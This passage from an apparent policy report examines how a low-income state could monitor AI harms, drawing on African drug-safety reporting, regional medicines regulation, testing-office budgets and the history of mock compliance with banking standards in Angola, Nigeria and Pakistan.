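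Even trained clinicians report only some of what they see. In a survey at a Ghanaian teaching hospital, *Knowledge, attitude and practice of physicians and nurses*, 28 of 107 doctors and nurses had come across a drug reaction in the previous six months, and eight of those 28 (29 percent) had sent in the form. The reporting rate for all reactions is probably lower, because some go unrecognised. In the three East African countries that received reports, no more than 1 percent of health facilities had sent any.

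The reports that do arrive often lack information. Sierra Leone collected 3,381 reports between 2008 and 2022, about 225 a year, with an average completeness score of 0.65. More than half did not say why the patient was taking the medicine. Reports from pharmacists scored highest, at 0.78. Those from physicians scored 0.54, slightly below the 0.60 for patients and other lay people, though the lay group sent only 80 reports.

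Reports may go unread after they arrive. Menang and colleagues surveyed 50 specialists from 34 low- and middle-income countries, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. All said their country had a working procedure for collecting reports, but only 54 percent said it had one for detecting signs of safety problems in them, and half did not know what share of the reports had been analysed. These countries copied most of their safety decisions from richer ones.

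Local reports have still helped find local faults. In one year Kenya's regulator detected 30 signals of substandard medicines and only one of a harmful side effect. A bad batch sold in one country may never show up in a global analysis, so the country has to find it itself.

### What training and money changed

Training can raise the number of reports quickly. The drug company GSK and PATH, a non-profit health organisation, paid to train health workers in Malawi, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of Congo and then mentor them regularly. Malawi had produced 22 reports between 2000 and 2016. According to *Challenges and lessons learned from four years of planning and implementing pharmacovigilance*, it produced 228 in the first 18 months of the project and another 283 in the next 12, nearly twice the earlier monthly rate. The project was due to last 18 months in each country, so if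 the mentors left on schedule, health workers kept reporting for at least a year without them.

Training seems to increase reporting mainly among the people who receive it. In Côte d'Ivoire, about 80 percent of reports came from the trained facilities. In Montenegro, pharmacists sent 293 reports in 2023 after a training programme, and 284 of them came from participants, according to *SMART Pharmacist*. Pharmacists' share of the country's reports rose from under 10 percent to 74 percent.

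PAVIA (Pharmacovigilance Africa) tried to strengthen whole pharmacovigilance systems in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Eswatini and Tanzania. It had 3 million euros from EDCTP, a European and African partnership that funds medical research. The project began with tuberculosis programmes that were introducing new drugs, and planned to pass on the lessons to HIV and malaria programmes. It also piloted a course with 121 health workers, who were then meant to train others. Assessors used much the same indicators at the start and the end, and tried to separate PAVIA's effects from those of other projects.

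Tanzania already had a law, a budget line and qualified staff in 2018, but very few reports, according to PAVIA's *Pharmacovigilance in the United Republic of Tanzania* (2023). The assessors suspected that health workers lacked time or equipment, or did not think reporting mattered. In Eswatini, the PAVIA project helped to start a national centre and recruit its staff, according to AIGHD's *PAVIA project's achievements in Eswatini gain international recognition* (2022). But PAVIA's *Eswatini* (2023) ends with plans that still include finding money for pharmacovigilance, so the centre's future depended on a new funder or the government's budget.

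Losing trained staff can be enough to stop a reporting system. Rwanda's regulator had computers, an internet connection and access to VigiFlow, but it lost the staff who could use the program and had not replaced them by 2018. It had received five reports since 2014.

The most ambitious project pooled reports across borders. In 2020 the African Union, with money from the Gates Foundation, adopted *Smart Safety Surveillance*, an approach promoted by WHO that concentrates scarce staff on a few new and important products. It applied the approach to COVID-19 vaccines in Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. *Empowering African Expertise* (Nambasa, Gunter and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. Health workers and patients reported through a phone app, the British medicines regulator helped to build a shared database and trained the staff, and a joint group of experts from the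 five countries reviewed the vaccine-symptom pairs that the software flagged. National authorities decided whether to act on the group's advice.

From April 2021 to December 2023 the group analysed 48,294 reports from the five countries, which have about 450 million people. That is roughly 40 reports per million people a year, for one type of product and at a time when vaccine safety was constantly in the news. The group found no new danger and made nine recommendations, such as giving patients better information. These are modest results for so many reports, but billions of people elsewhere had received the same vaccines, and other regulators had already found many of the rare side effects. The project may be more valuable as practice for monitoring a product that Africa uses first.

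Mass treatment campaigns don't automatically produce safety reports. In Sierra Leone, reporting peaked when campaigns against worms and infectious diseases included active reporting. But *Comparative Assessment of the Pharmacovigilance Systems within the Neglected Tropical Diseases Programs* (Barry, Olsson and colleagues, 2021) found that treatment programmes for such diseases in four East African countries had received no reports in a year.

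### Waiting for reports or following patients

*Active surveillance* means examining a defined group of people whether or not anyone has reported a problem. In Botswana's Tsepamo study, for example, midwives examined every baby born at eight government hospitals from 2014, and at 18 from 2018 (Zash, Holmes and colleagues, 2019, *Neural tube defects by antiretroviral and HIV exposure in the Tsepamo Study*). Research assistants photographed major abnormalities, and a specialist who did not know which drugs the mother had taken judged the pictures. The researchers therefore knew how many babies had been exposed to each drug as well as how many had a defect.

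In 2018 it reported a warning about dolutegravir, an HIV drug that is more effective and easier to tolerate than many older ones. Four of the 426 babies whose mothers were taking the drug at conception had neural tube defects, which are severe malformations of the brain or spine, according to *Gene-nutrient interactions that impact magnesium homeostasis increase risk for neural tube defects*. That was 0.94 percent, compared with 0.12 percent for other HIV drugs. At the lower rate, 426 births would produce about half a case on average, and the chance of four or more would be only about 1 in 500.

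Regulators and WHO issued warnings, and some countries steered women who might become pregnant away from the drug. Meanwhile, the midwives went on counting.

| Report | Dolutegravir at conception | Other HIV drugs at conception |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.94% | 0.12% |
| 2019 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2020 | 0.19% | 0.11% |

The figures come from a summary in *Dolutegravir in pregnant mice is associated with increased rates of fetal defects*. By 2022 the study covered about 70 percent of Botswana's births, and the gap had practically closed. Zash, Holmes and colleagues (2022) called the yearly updates increasingly reassuring in *Update on neural tube defects with antiretroviral exposure in the Tsepamo Study*. The original warning was probably mostly a coincidence, as will happen now and then when researchers watch many drugs and many defects. Publishing it was still reasonable, since a true rate of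 0.94 percent would have meant hundreds of avoidable malformations.

A voluntary registry could not have settled the matter. *Current perspectives on paediatric HIV management from the Mexico International Aids Society* reports that by 2019 an international pregnancy registry had collected only 248 cases of dolutegravir use at conception, with one defect. With so few cases, the true rate could have been below 0.1 percent or above 2 percent. Only 7 percent of the registry's data came from Africa, where most people with HIV live.

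Active surveillance is expensive, and PAVIA did not consider it feasible to routinely record every adverse event in tuberculosis patients. It suggested recording all events for a limited period and otherwise asking clinics to report only serious ones.

### What carries over to AI

Clinicians learn that medicines have side effects, and many know where to report them. People who use AI at home have no such training and may not realise that a wrong answer harmed them. Consumers submit 41 percent of the reports in VigiBase, but only 2.4 percent of reports in Sierra Leone. An AI reporting system in a low-income country will therefore receive reports mostly from institutions at first. The best places to start are institutions that already send reports, such as an HIV programme, which could add half an hour on AI to an existing training course. Ethiopia trained 1,300 health workers and officials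 in drug safety in one year, and Kenya trained 384.

A state's ability to count exposure to medicines or AI depends on who holds the records. A health system can use its prescriptions to estimate how many people took a drug. *Strengthening therapeutic adherence and pharmacovigilance to antimalarial treatment in Manaus, Brazil* describes a Smart Safety Surveillance project at 74 health units that register every malaria patient they treat. But none of the four East African regulators had data on how much medicine people used, only on how much their countries imported. An AI supplier's computers count every question, so a ministry or hospital can ask for monthly totals in its contract. When people use a chatbot directly, nobody outside the company knows how many questions they ask.

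The cause of an incident may sometimes be easier to judge for AI than for drugs. An official can put the same question to a chatbot a hundred times without hurting anyone, whereas a doctor cannot ethically give a dangerous drug again to see whether the reaction returns. Repeating the question works only if the clinic kept the conversation and the supplier still runs the same version. Answers also vary between attempts, so a single good answer is weak evidence that the chatbot was not at fault.

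Repeating a conversation will not reveal the cause of some harms. If a chatbot gradually makes lonely users more isolated, no single answer is the cause, so officials would have to compare numbers of cases, as they do for drug side effects.

### What AI incident databases capture

AI has no equivalent of VigiBase, which collects reports from national authorities. The best-known public collections of AI incidents depend mainly on journalism. Volunteers and editors add cases to the AI Incident Database, mostly from published articles, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find them in the news. Both lean towards countries with a large English-language press, especially the United States. The cases they include from poorer countries tend to be public already, such as a faked recording of a politician before an election.

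The dosing fault in the 40 clinics would appear in neither collection unless a reporter heard of it. An official can search both for the country's name in an afternoon, which is worthwhile because a product that failed elsewhere may be on sale at home. Finding nothing is no more reassuring than Rwanda's zero drug reports. The public repository that the Paris Call's signatories promised could fill part of the gap if it accepts reports from governments as well as companies.

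### How many reports the example state would get

Nobody knows how often AI seriously harms people in a country like the example state, so any calculation has to start from assumptions. Suppose that one in 3,000 of the state's 3 million regular users suffers a serious harm each year, for a total of 1,000 harms. Suppose also that 5 percent of these harms are reported to officials, well below the 29 percent in the Ghanaian hospital because most users are not clinicians. The state would then receive 50 reports a year, or 1.7 per million inhabitants, a lower rate than Tanzania's for medicines.

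Fifty reports a year would cover many products and kinds of harm. If one fault, such as a chatbot giving wrong doses for children, caused 2 percent of the harms, officials would see about one report of it a year and would have no reason to think it was part of a pattern.

Under the rule that Panajotovikj and Mestres use, a signal needs at least five reports. It might seem that five such states could pool their data and find the fault within a year. But they would only expect five reports on average, and the chance of actually getting five or more would be about 56 percent. With ten states and ten expected reports, it rises to 97 percent. The number of states needed is therefore

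N = 10 / (U × h × r × s)

where U is the number of users in each state, h the yearly rate of harm, r the share of harms that get reported and s the share that the fault causes. In the example, 3,000,000 × 1/3,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1, so N is 10.

Ten reports of a wrong dose for a child would also stand out from the rest. Suppose the ten states have 500 reports, 100 of them about this chatbot. If ten of those 100 describe a wrong dose for a child, compared with eight of the 400 about other products, the rates are 10 percent and 2 percent. The ratio is 5, and the lower end of its interval is about 2.

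| Share of harms reported | Reports a year in the example state | Of these, about the fault | States of the same size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.2 | 50 |
| 5% | 50 | 1 | 10 |
| 20% | 200 | 4 | 3 |

If only 1 percent of incidents were reported, the pool would need nearly as many countries as Africa has. Raising the share from 5 to 20 percent would help as much as recruiting seven more states, and Malawi's results suggest that training could achieve an increase of that size, at least among health workers. The states would also have to describe incidents in the same way and record the model version. If the developer replaces the model every three months and each version has its own faults, only a quarter of the yearly reports will concern any one version, and the pool will need 40 states instead of 10.

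Pooling helps only with products that several countries use. If a local reseller caused the fault by rewriting the chatbot's instructions, the other nine states would have nothing to add, just as they could not help Kenya find a bad batch of tablets.

One good report may be enough if officials can reproduce the fault. In the 40 clinics, 2 percent of the answers about children's doses were dangerous. If officials put 150 such questions to the chatbot, they would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. A nurse could judge all 150 answers in 12 and a half hours. The ministry should therefore ask clinics to attach the conversation to every report, even if they leave other boxes on the form empty.

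The state could also follow Tsepamo's example and look for dangerous answers itself instead of waiting for reports. Ten of the 40 clinics would together produce about 50 children's doses a day. If a second nurse checked each one, the clinics would have a 95 percent chance of finding a dangerous answer within three days, whereas the doctor's report took nine days to arrive. At five minutes a dose, the checks would take each clinic 25 minutes a day. Over 250 working days, that adds up to about 130 days of nurses' time across the ten clinics, too much for a country short of nurses. Checking only for the first ten working days after each update, four times a year, would take about 21 days.

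## Finding staff, money and regional partners

Checking ministries and hospitals, reading foreign evaluations, testing chatbots and following up incident reports take staff time. The example state's 35 officials can together spare only 420 working days a year, and its government has a million dollars to hire more staff. National institutes that test frontier models spend far more, but anyone who reads their reports can use much of that work.

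### What a testing institute costs

The UK's AI Security Institute has 66 million pounds a year (about 89 million dollars), more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. In October 2026 the British government promised it another 120 million pounds, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The EU's AI Office started with 46.5 million euros, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, and Canada gave its institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years.

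The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a small budget. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and a government loan brings the total to about $15 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would allow it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody yet knew how much the job required.

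The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the center's costs by listing the tasks the government had assigned to it and the staff each would need. Basic tests and standards would cost 26 million dollars a year, and the full list 84 million. Each technical employee would cost about 350,000 dollars, including a salary of 195,200, so the example state's million dollars would pay for fewer than three at American rates. Computing adds 8 percent to the cost of staff and overheads. Developing tests and standards is the largest item, at 24.6 million dollars, but a state that borrows its tests avoids most of that cost. Monitoring the field and running the tests costs 13.7 million.

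A bigger budget would not give the American center more authority. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center had little influence on the decision to block foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and that in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Under the rule for reference evaluators, the example state would have to suspend the center until it can publish again, and rely on the British institute to assess weapons and cyber risks.

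No government can match what AI companies pay. Below senior level, staff at the British institute earn at most 145,000 pounds, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In return, they get early access to the strongest models, and ministers listen to them. A poor state cannot offer the models or the money. But its engineers are more likely to have offers from a local bank or a foreign firm that hires remotely than from an AI company, and a government can sometimes compete with those offers.

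### An office of six

An office needs at least six people to do the work. It belongs inside the data protection authority, which already has legal powers and a payroll.

| Post or item | Work | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Head, a lawyer | Writes contract terms and guidance, signs decisions, reviews the list of foreign evaluators | $60,000 |
| Two test engineers | Read foreign reports, compare product versions, run local tests | $150,000 |
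| Inspector | Checks the AI evidence of 50 ministries, banks and large hospitals | $40,000 |
| Incident officer with clinical training | Reads reports, tries to reproduce faults, sends warnings | $40,000 |
| Review coordinator | Hires nurses and native speakers, checks translations, stands in for the incident officer | $30,000 |
| Reviewers' fees | 4,000 hours at $10 | $40,000 |
| Model access and computing | Includes a local computer for downloadable models | $80,000 |
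| Training for clinics, banks and ministries | Teaches staff to recognise and report incidents | $150,000 |
| Joint exercises, travel and regional fees | Pays for a place in shared testing | $70,000 |
| Outside legal and technical help | Covers what six people don't know | $70,000 |
| Office, security and software | | $70,000 |
| Reserve | | $200,000 |
| Total | | $1,000,000 |

The costs are assumptions for a country where an engineer on the ordinary government pay scale costs 25,000 dollars a year. The test engineers cost three times that, which other officials may resent. A government can reduce this resentment by hiring them on fixed-term contracts outside the pay scale, but it will then have to replace them more often.

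One engineer could probably handle the workload, but a second would make the office less likely to lose all its testers in the same year. If each engineer has a 30 percent chance of leaving in any year and they decide independently, the chance of losing both is 9 percent. The true figure would be somewhat higher, since one employer may hire both.

Testing costs more in staff time than in computing. The health chatbot's local test took 50 hours of nurses' time, or 500 dollars at 10 dollars an hour. At two cents an answer, generating its 300 answers would cost 6 dollars. With a similar review every month as well, one chatbot would take 650 hours of nurses' time a year, so the fees in the table cover six chatbots. Agents cost more to test because each task takes many steps. At 3 dollars a task, running the international network's 156 tasks in three languages would cost about 1,400 dollars, and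 the engineers would want to repeat the run.

These sums are small for a government but not for a university or a charity. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's brief for the Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 people who assess AI systems in Asia, Latin America and Africa. Access to closed models can cost them thousands of dollars, and many named the shortage of computing power as a major obstacle. Only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI, but an office that mostly rents models over the internet can do without one.

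Six people working 220 days each supply 1,320 working days a year, three times what the existing officials can spare. They could spend the 300 days needed to read developers' reports on every model, but that time is better spent visiting hospitals, where inspectors can see who checks a chatbot's answers.

The reserve would cover the six salaries for seven months if parliament passed the budget late, or pay for emergency testing if a fault turned up in a product that every clinic used.

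### How African regulators share medicines reviews

The office still could not test everything the country's citizens use, and neighbouring countries will be buying many of the same products. Medicines regulators in the same position began sharing their reviews more than a decade ago. They vary widely in size. *Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections (2016–2022)* lists 33 staff at Burundi's regulator and 400 at Uganda's. Burundi had two people who could inspect a medicines factory, while Tanzania had 92.

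In southern Africa, four regulators started a joint scheme in October 2013 and named it ZaZiBoNa, after the first two letters of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia. They all had large backlogs, lost trained staff and lacked the skills to assess some types of product, according to *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency*. All 16 members of the Southern African Development Community have since joined, though only nine participate actively.

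A company can use the scheme if it applies to at least two of the countries and lets them share its file. One regulator writes the first review and another checks it. The assessors then meet to agree on a recommendation, and WHO checks the quality. *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* reports that in the six years to October 2019 they held 24 such meetings and considered 289 products, 95 percent of them generics. Of the 203 products they finished, 56 percent got a positive recommendation and 20 percent a negative one, and companies withdrew the rest. The negative recommendations suggest that the assessors did not simply approve every application. The regulators also held 16 training sessions in that time, and Zimbabwe's regulator found the joint reviews a good way to learn.

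By December 2021, the median time to a recommendation was 12 months, according to *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency*, much less than some members took on their own. Even so, the scheme remained a minor route to registration. *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe* reports that in Zimbabwe, a founding member, the scheme produced 11 percent of registrations in 2017 and 2019 and 4 percent in 2018.

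The East African Community has run a similar procedure since 2015. Tanzania's regulator receives the application, two countries review it, and by day 90 assessors from seven regulators meet to discuss it. The final recommendation is due by day 300. In about ten years the assessors have held 25 sessions, reviewed about 202 products and recommended 107, according to *Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities*. *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* reports a median of 372 days from application to decision in the early years. The regulators took about 200 of those days and the companies took the other 170.

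The East African secretariat can recommend a medicine but not license it, so the company must then apply to each country separately and pay each one's fee, according to *Industrial perceptions of medicines regulatory harmonization in the East African Community*. The countries' target for issuing the licence is 116 days, but all five authorities that Mashingia and colleagues examined took far longer. ZaZiBoNa isn't a legal authority either, and its members send the company different questions about the same product at different times, according to *Evaluation of the Good Review Practices*. The time taken by the last administrative step alone varies widely. *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines* reports a target of 14 days in South Africa and an actual time of more than 180 days in Mozambique.

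The African Medicines Agency, a continental body based in Rwanda, may make the joint part of the work smoother. The African Union adopted its treaty in February 2019, but the treaty came into force only in November 2021, and the agency got its first director-general in 2025. Its main role is to coordinate and support national regulators, which will still issue licences, so the final delay is likely to remain.

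AI would make that delay much worse. If a developer replaces its model every three months, a 12-month joint review will be three or four versions out of date before any ministry has begun its own procedure. A regional AI scheme should therefore share tests rather than approvals. Ten neighbours that each contributed 70,000 dollars, the sum in the example state's table, could jointly employ nine engineers to run the same questions on every new version within days. The ministries would agree beforehand how to act on the results. For instance, each ministry might have to remove a product that fails from its approved list within two weeks or publish its reasons for keeping it.

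### Regional AI bodies

In September 2025, the Global Center on AI Governance's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* found no dedicated AI safety institute in any African country. It called for a continental institute, with tests in at least 25 African languages.

Eswatini, a kingdom of little more than a million people, now has the nearest thing to a national centre. Its standards authority and AICE Africa, which supplies the AI expertise, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane on 27 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). The centre will start with the authority's own operations, including an AI platform for handling standards, inspections and certificates. Before it can certify other people's AI systems, it needs validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation, none of which it has yet. This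 cautious order is sensible, because an authority that has run an AI system itself will ask better questions about someone else's. AICE Africa is helping to build the authority's platform and will also help to train the people who assess AI, so somebody else should assess the platform.

The Africa AI Council came out of a summit in Kigali in April 2025. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 governments, initiated it to help African economies make use of AI. A month later, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) noted in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* that the council had published no agenda and would probably avoid heavy regulation. They urged it to set up a working group on safety at once and a permanent task force later. They also described Africa as excluded from the international network of AI testing bodies. This is slightly overstated, since Kenya has belonged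 to the network from its first meeting, but Kenya is the only member from a continent of more than fifty countries.

| Body | In place | Announced or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Eswatini centre | A partnership, and work on the standards authority's own systems | A testing laboratory, courses for auditors and regulators, certification, a summit in July 2027 |
| Africa AI Council | Endorsement by a summit; partners that provide its secretariat | The safety working group and task force, which only researchers have proposed |
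| University of Cape Town's African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace | A host university and a place in a British and Canadian funding programme | Open research, tools that detect risks in several African languages, training for students and officials |
| ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states | Singapore's institute, which already tests models in several languages | A regional AI safety network, which the leaders agreed to set up in October 2025 |
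| Kenya in the international network | Work on joint tests, such as judging Kiswahili answers | An AI commissioner, in a bill that a Senate committee wants to drop |
| United Nations | A Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel | A voluntary fund for AI capacity, with a target of 3 billion dollars |

The example state could benefit now from Singapore's published methods and, if it can get a place in them, from the network's joint exercises. It should send someone to the Mbabane summit but not budget for the laboratory. The UN's fund would change what dozens of governments could afford if the money came, but the amount is still only a target, and ministries can't hire engineers on that basis.

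### Donors, departures and company money

Donors have paid for much of what African regulators share. ZaZiBoNa relies on contributions from its members, fees for factory inspections, and support from the World Bank, the Gates Foundation, a British aid programme and others. *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* predicts that it will survive without donors, because the heads of the agencies insisted from the start that their countries invest in it, and because they kept its costs low. The newer AI bodies lack these safeguards. The Cape Town hub depends on two foreign governments, and the African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined rely on temporary support.

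Donors also decide what the research they fund will measure. When Britain announced the Cape Town hub, it also announced a 2.75-million-pound project to run experiments on whether AI tools improve people's lives in Africa and Asia. iAfrica describes the project as part of a wider 7.5-million-dollar partnership with Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Governments need to know whether a tutoring app teaches anything, but they also need to know how often it gives children dangerous advice, which an experiment on exam results will not measure.

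The example state can limit the damage from losing a donor by paying its six salaries from its own budget and using grants only for one-off expenses, such as a training course or a computer. It would then keep its engineers if the grants stopped.

Help from the companies themselves is harder to turn down. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to 200 million pounds in free use of their models, more than the extra funding the AI Security Institute received in the same announcement. The conflict of interest is indirect, because the lab will use AI to detect biological threats and does not judge AI companies. Still, a government that relies on such a gift risks losing it when it disagrees with the giver. A small state may be tempted by a similar offer but has little need for it, since its testing bills run to thousands of dollars and it can pay the listed price.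 If it does accept credits, it should publish the amount and keep enough in its own budget to continue without them.

A small office is also vulnerable to losing the people it trains. The British institute treats a few years' service as a "tour of duty" and can expect to replace those who leave. A ministry with two engineers cannot, so its engineers should document how every test works, and the office should temporarily exchange staff with the central bank and the health ministry. Some who leave will take jobs at local banks and hospitals, which will then have someone who can understand a test report.

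### Other uses for the money

Tamsin Deasey-Weinstein, who leads AI work in the Cayman Islands' national digital strategy, argues in *When the framework doesn't fit* that small states are good places to test new ways of governing AI. In a territory of 89,000 people, every relevant decision-maker can meet in one room, and officials can try out a rule and revise it within months. The Cayman government plans to use its financial regulator and its ombudsman instead of creating an AI regulator. The argument about speed is convincing, but the article reports plans and contacts, and no trial has been completed yet. The Cayman Islands are also rich and have an experienced financial regulator. A country of 30 million people can use the method on a smaller scale by trying its purchasing rule in three ministries before extending it. It should not let products that no one has evaluated be tested on its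 patients.

Development economists tend to put AI adoption first. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* warns that indebted governments have little room for AI industrial policy and often measure its full cost badly. It recommends better governance and conditions in which firms can put AI to work. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* favours cheap, specialised "small AI" in local languages, along with electricity, connectivity and skills. Both are good arguments against buying a national supercomputer, but much weaker ones against an office that costs 33 cents per regular user. The World Bank also recommends rules to manage the risks.

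Basic data protection is a stronger competing use of the money. If an ordinary official costs 20,000 dollars a year, the same million would pay for 50 more officials at the data protection authority, which now has 25. They would enforce an existing law against harms people already complain about. An authority that cannot yet answer its privacy complaints should probably hire people to do that first.

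The choice is less stark if the AI office sits inside the authority. The lawyer, the inspector and the incident officer can work on privacy cases when there is too little AI work, and the clinics' training can cover both subjects. Only the engineers, the reviewers' fees and the model access are specific to AI, and they cost 270,000 dollars in total. A cautious government could start with one engineer and two chatbots, and add the rest once hospitals and banks submit evidence that needs testing.

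## Telling real compliance from mock compliance

The example state could hire six officials, endorse the Paris Call and publish a list of foreign evaluators without changing how its hospitals and ministries use AI. Someone who read only the documents would not notice. Such *mock compliance* has a long history in bank regulation, and researchers have worked out when governments resort to it and which signs reveal it.

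### When governments comply only on paper

After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Western governments and international lenders pressed the countries it had hit to adopt Western practices in bank supervision, company law and financial disclosure. In *Governing finance*, Walter studied how Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand responded. All four ended up with some degree of mock compliance. The crisis was deep and families owned many of the large firms, so obeying the new standards would have been expensive for companies and would have lost governments many supporters. In Malaysia and Thailand, for example, family-owned banks fought the disclosure rules because the rules would have revealed how much the banks lent to their owners' other businesses.

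In Walter's account, mock compliance arises under three conditions: outsiders press hard for a standard, obeying it would hurt powerful domestic groups that the government can't risk offending, and outsiders cannot easily see what happens after adoption. The government then gets credit for the rule without angering those groups by enforcing it. If one condition is missing, there is less reason to pretend. Without pressure, a government can decline to adopt the rule, as Ethiopia did with Basel II. If no powerful group loses, the government has little reason to avoid enforcement, and if outsiders can see what happens, pretending earns no credit.

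The third condition depends on what outsiders want to know as well as what they can find out. Jones (2020) notes in *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* that credit rating agencies and foreign lenders may suspect mock compliance but have no reason to investigate it.

Jones (2020), in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*, distinguishes mock compliance, which is deliberate, from two honest failures. A diligent regulator may lack the staff to check its banks, and banks may try to follow a rule that is too complicated for them.

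Development researchers describe a related problem that needs no intention to deceive. A weak state adopts the outward appearance of institutions that work elsewhere, which hides the fact that its own do not work. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013), in *Looking Like a State*, call this *isomorphic mimicry*, a term from biology, where a harmless fly may have the stripes of a wasp. They argue that donors prolong the problem by rewarding new laws and agencies with money and approval, which leaves little reason to improve results, so a state can stay stuck for decades.

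Overloading a new institution makes mock compliance worse. In *Capability Traps*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews use the term *premature load bearing* for demands that an institution is too young to meet. Such demands can weaken or even destroy the ability it already has. Kenya's stalled AI bill would have run this risk by giving a new commissioner sixteen functions. If the office could manage only three of them, it would still have to write an annual report on all sixteen.

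The mimicry argument is hard to apply to new institutions, because one that will eventually work also begins as a name, a law and a few desks. Only its later behaviour can show whether it works or only imitates one that does, so the country cases matter more than the theory.

### Angola, Nigeria and Pakistan

For its eleven case studies, the Oxford project on Basel standards interviewed more than 200 regulators, bankers and other experts, mostly between September 2016 and February 2018 (Global Economic Governance Programme, *Developing countries navigating global banking standards*). The researchers classed Angola, Nigeria and Vietnam as cases of mock compliance. They could count a country's rules by reading them, but had to judge enforcement from interviews and other qualitative evidence, so the mock compliance label is less certain than the rule counts.

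Angola wrote capital rules based on Basel I into law in 1991 but enforced them erratically for the rest of the decade. In 2011 the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank found that it largely met only 8 of the Basel Committee's 25 Core Principles for bank supervisors. Its leaders had an incentive not to improve supervision. Public bodies held stakes in banks with about 90 percent of the banking system's assets, and the largest state bank lent to senior politicians and officers, often without collateral and without expecting repayment. By 2017, 30 percent of that bank's loans were impaired.

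The pressure on Angola came through its need for dollars. It imports much of what it consumes and pays through accounts at foreign banks. When the oil price fell in 2014, business with Angola became less profitable for these banks, while American and European authorities were threatening them with large fines for handling dirty money. Several closed their Angolan accounts. According to Soares de Oliveira and Engebretsen, in *Angola*, the Angolan authorities drafted 41 new regulations between 2014 and 2016, including Basel II, but enforced them unevenly.

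The Angolan chapter in Jones's book, by the same two researchers, shows that most private banks already lent cautiously and could meet the new capital rules. The state banks could not, and the regulator let them fall behind. One foreign banker complained of excessive paperwork and said public banks escaped it for political reasons. The country's leading lender, BESA, collapsed in 2014 with $5.7 billion in bad loans and could not identify many of its borrowers. An official at an international lender said that everybody could see something was wrong but the regulator lacked the autonomy to step in. A shortage of skills explains only part of this, since Angola had hired many foreign consultants. The chapter takes its title from "for the English to see", a Portuguese expression for things done for show.

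Nigeria's regulators both promoted Basel II and held back its enforcement. Dafe reports in *Nigeria* that they and the large banks wanted the rules, which took effect in 2014. Enforcing them quickly would have forced the regulators to intervene in several fragile banks that employed many people and lent to local firms. Politicians would have resisted, and depositors might have panicked. When the oil price fell and a recession followed in 2016, enforcement slowed further.

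Official scores were a poor guide to the health of Nigeria's banks. The country largely met 14 of the 25 Core Principles in 2002 and 18 in 2012, but a crisis struck the whole banking system in between.

Later figures could mislead an outsider in the opposite direction. In a June 2025 circular, the Central Bank of Nigeria (2025) ended concessions from the COVID-19 pandemic, including waivers of the limit on lending to a single borrower. An analyst quoted in African Business' *CBN banking capitalisation enters last lap* (2026) put bad loans at 7 percent on average once banks had to classify them properly, above the central bank's 5 percent limit. Anyone who judged the regulator by the share of bad loans would have concluded that supervision had got worse just as it became stricter. The same will happen with AI incidents, because an office that starts looking for them will find more.

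Pakistan is the best candidate for real compliance. By January 2019 it had adopted 14 of 18 components of Basel II and III, more than any of the other ten cases. International lenders had pushed it into Basel I in the 1980s. Politicians who wanted a larger financial industry then took up Basel II, and the regulators followed. The banks called for Basel III once they had expanded abroad. Jones describes Pakistan as one of the few countries where politicians, regulators and large banks all wanted the standards. Walter's second condition was therefore missing, because the groups that could have blocked enforcement expected to gain from it. Kenya came close to this position, since its central bank was independent and its banks already held enough capital to have little to fear. But the evidence for Pakistan is mainly about which rules it adopted and who supported them.

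### Rich states also delay and dilute

Rich states also adopt standards while avoiding the burden of complying with them. Japan formally applied Basel I but kept national accounting rules that let its banks hold much less capital than the standard intended. This evasion was more sophisticated than Angola's because outsiders had to understand Japanese accounting to notice it.

Some rich states deviate from standards openly. In 2014 the Basel Committee judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of its four grades. The EU had published its exceptions, so it wasn't deceiving anyone.

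Delay falls between real and mock compliance. Mitchell (2021), in *The Power of Delay*, compiled data on when members of the Basel Committee put each part of Basel III into effect between 2011 and 2019. In countries where companies depend mainly on banks for finance, rather than on investors in shares and bonds, governments tended to bring in the parts that banks liked sooner and the parts they disliked later. Mitchell attributes this to the economy's need for healthy banks, which protects them even when they don't lobby. The data cover when the rules took effect, so they are weak evidence of whether banks obeyed them.

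Members can at least check one another. The Basel Committee's *RCAP* describes a programme, begun in 2012, that assesses whether members adopt the rules on time and whether those rules match the standard. It also assesses whether banks in different countries get consistent results from the rules, which is the hardest question and the most useful.

### Who presses, who pays and who can see

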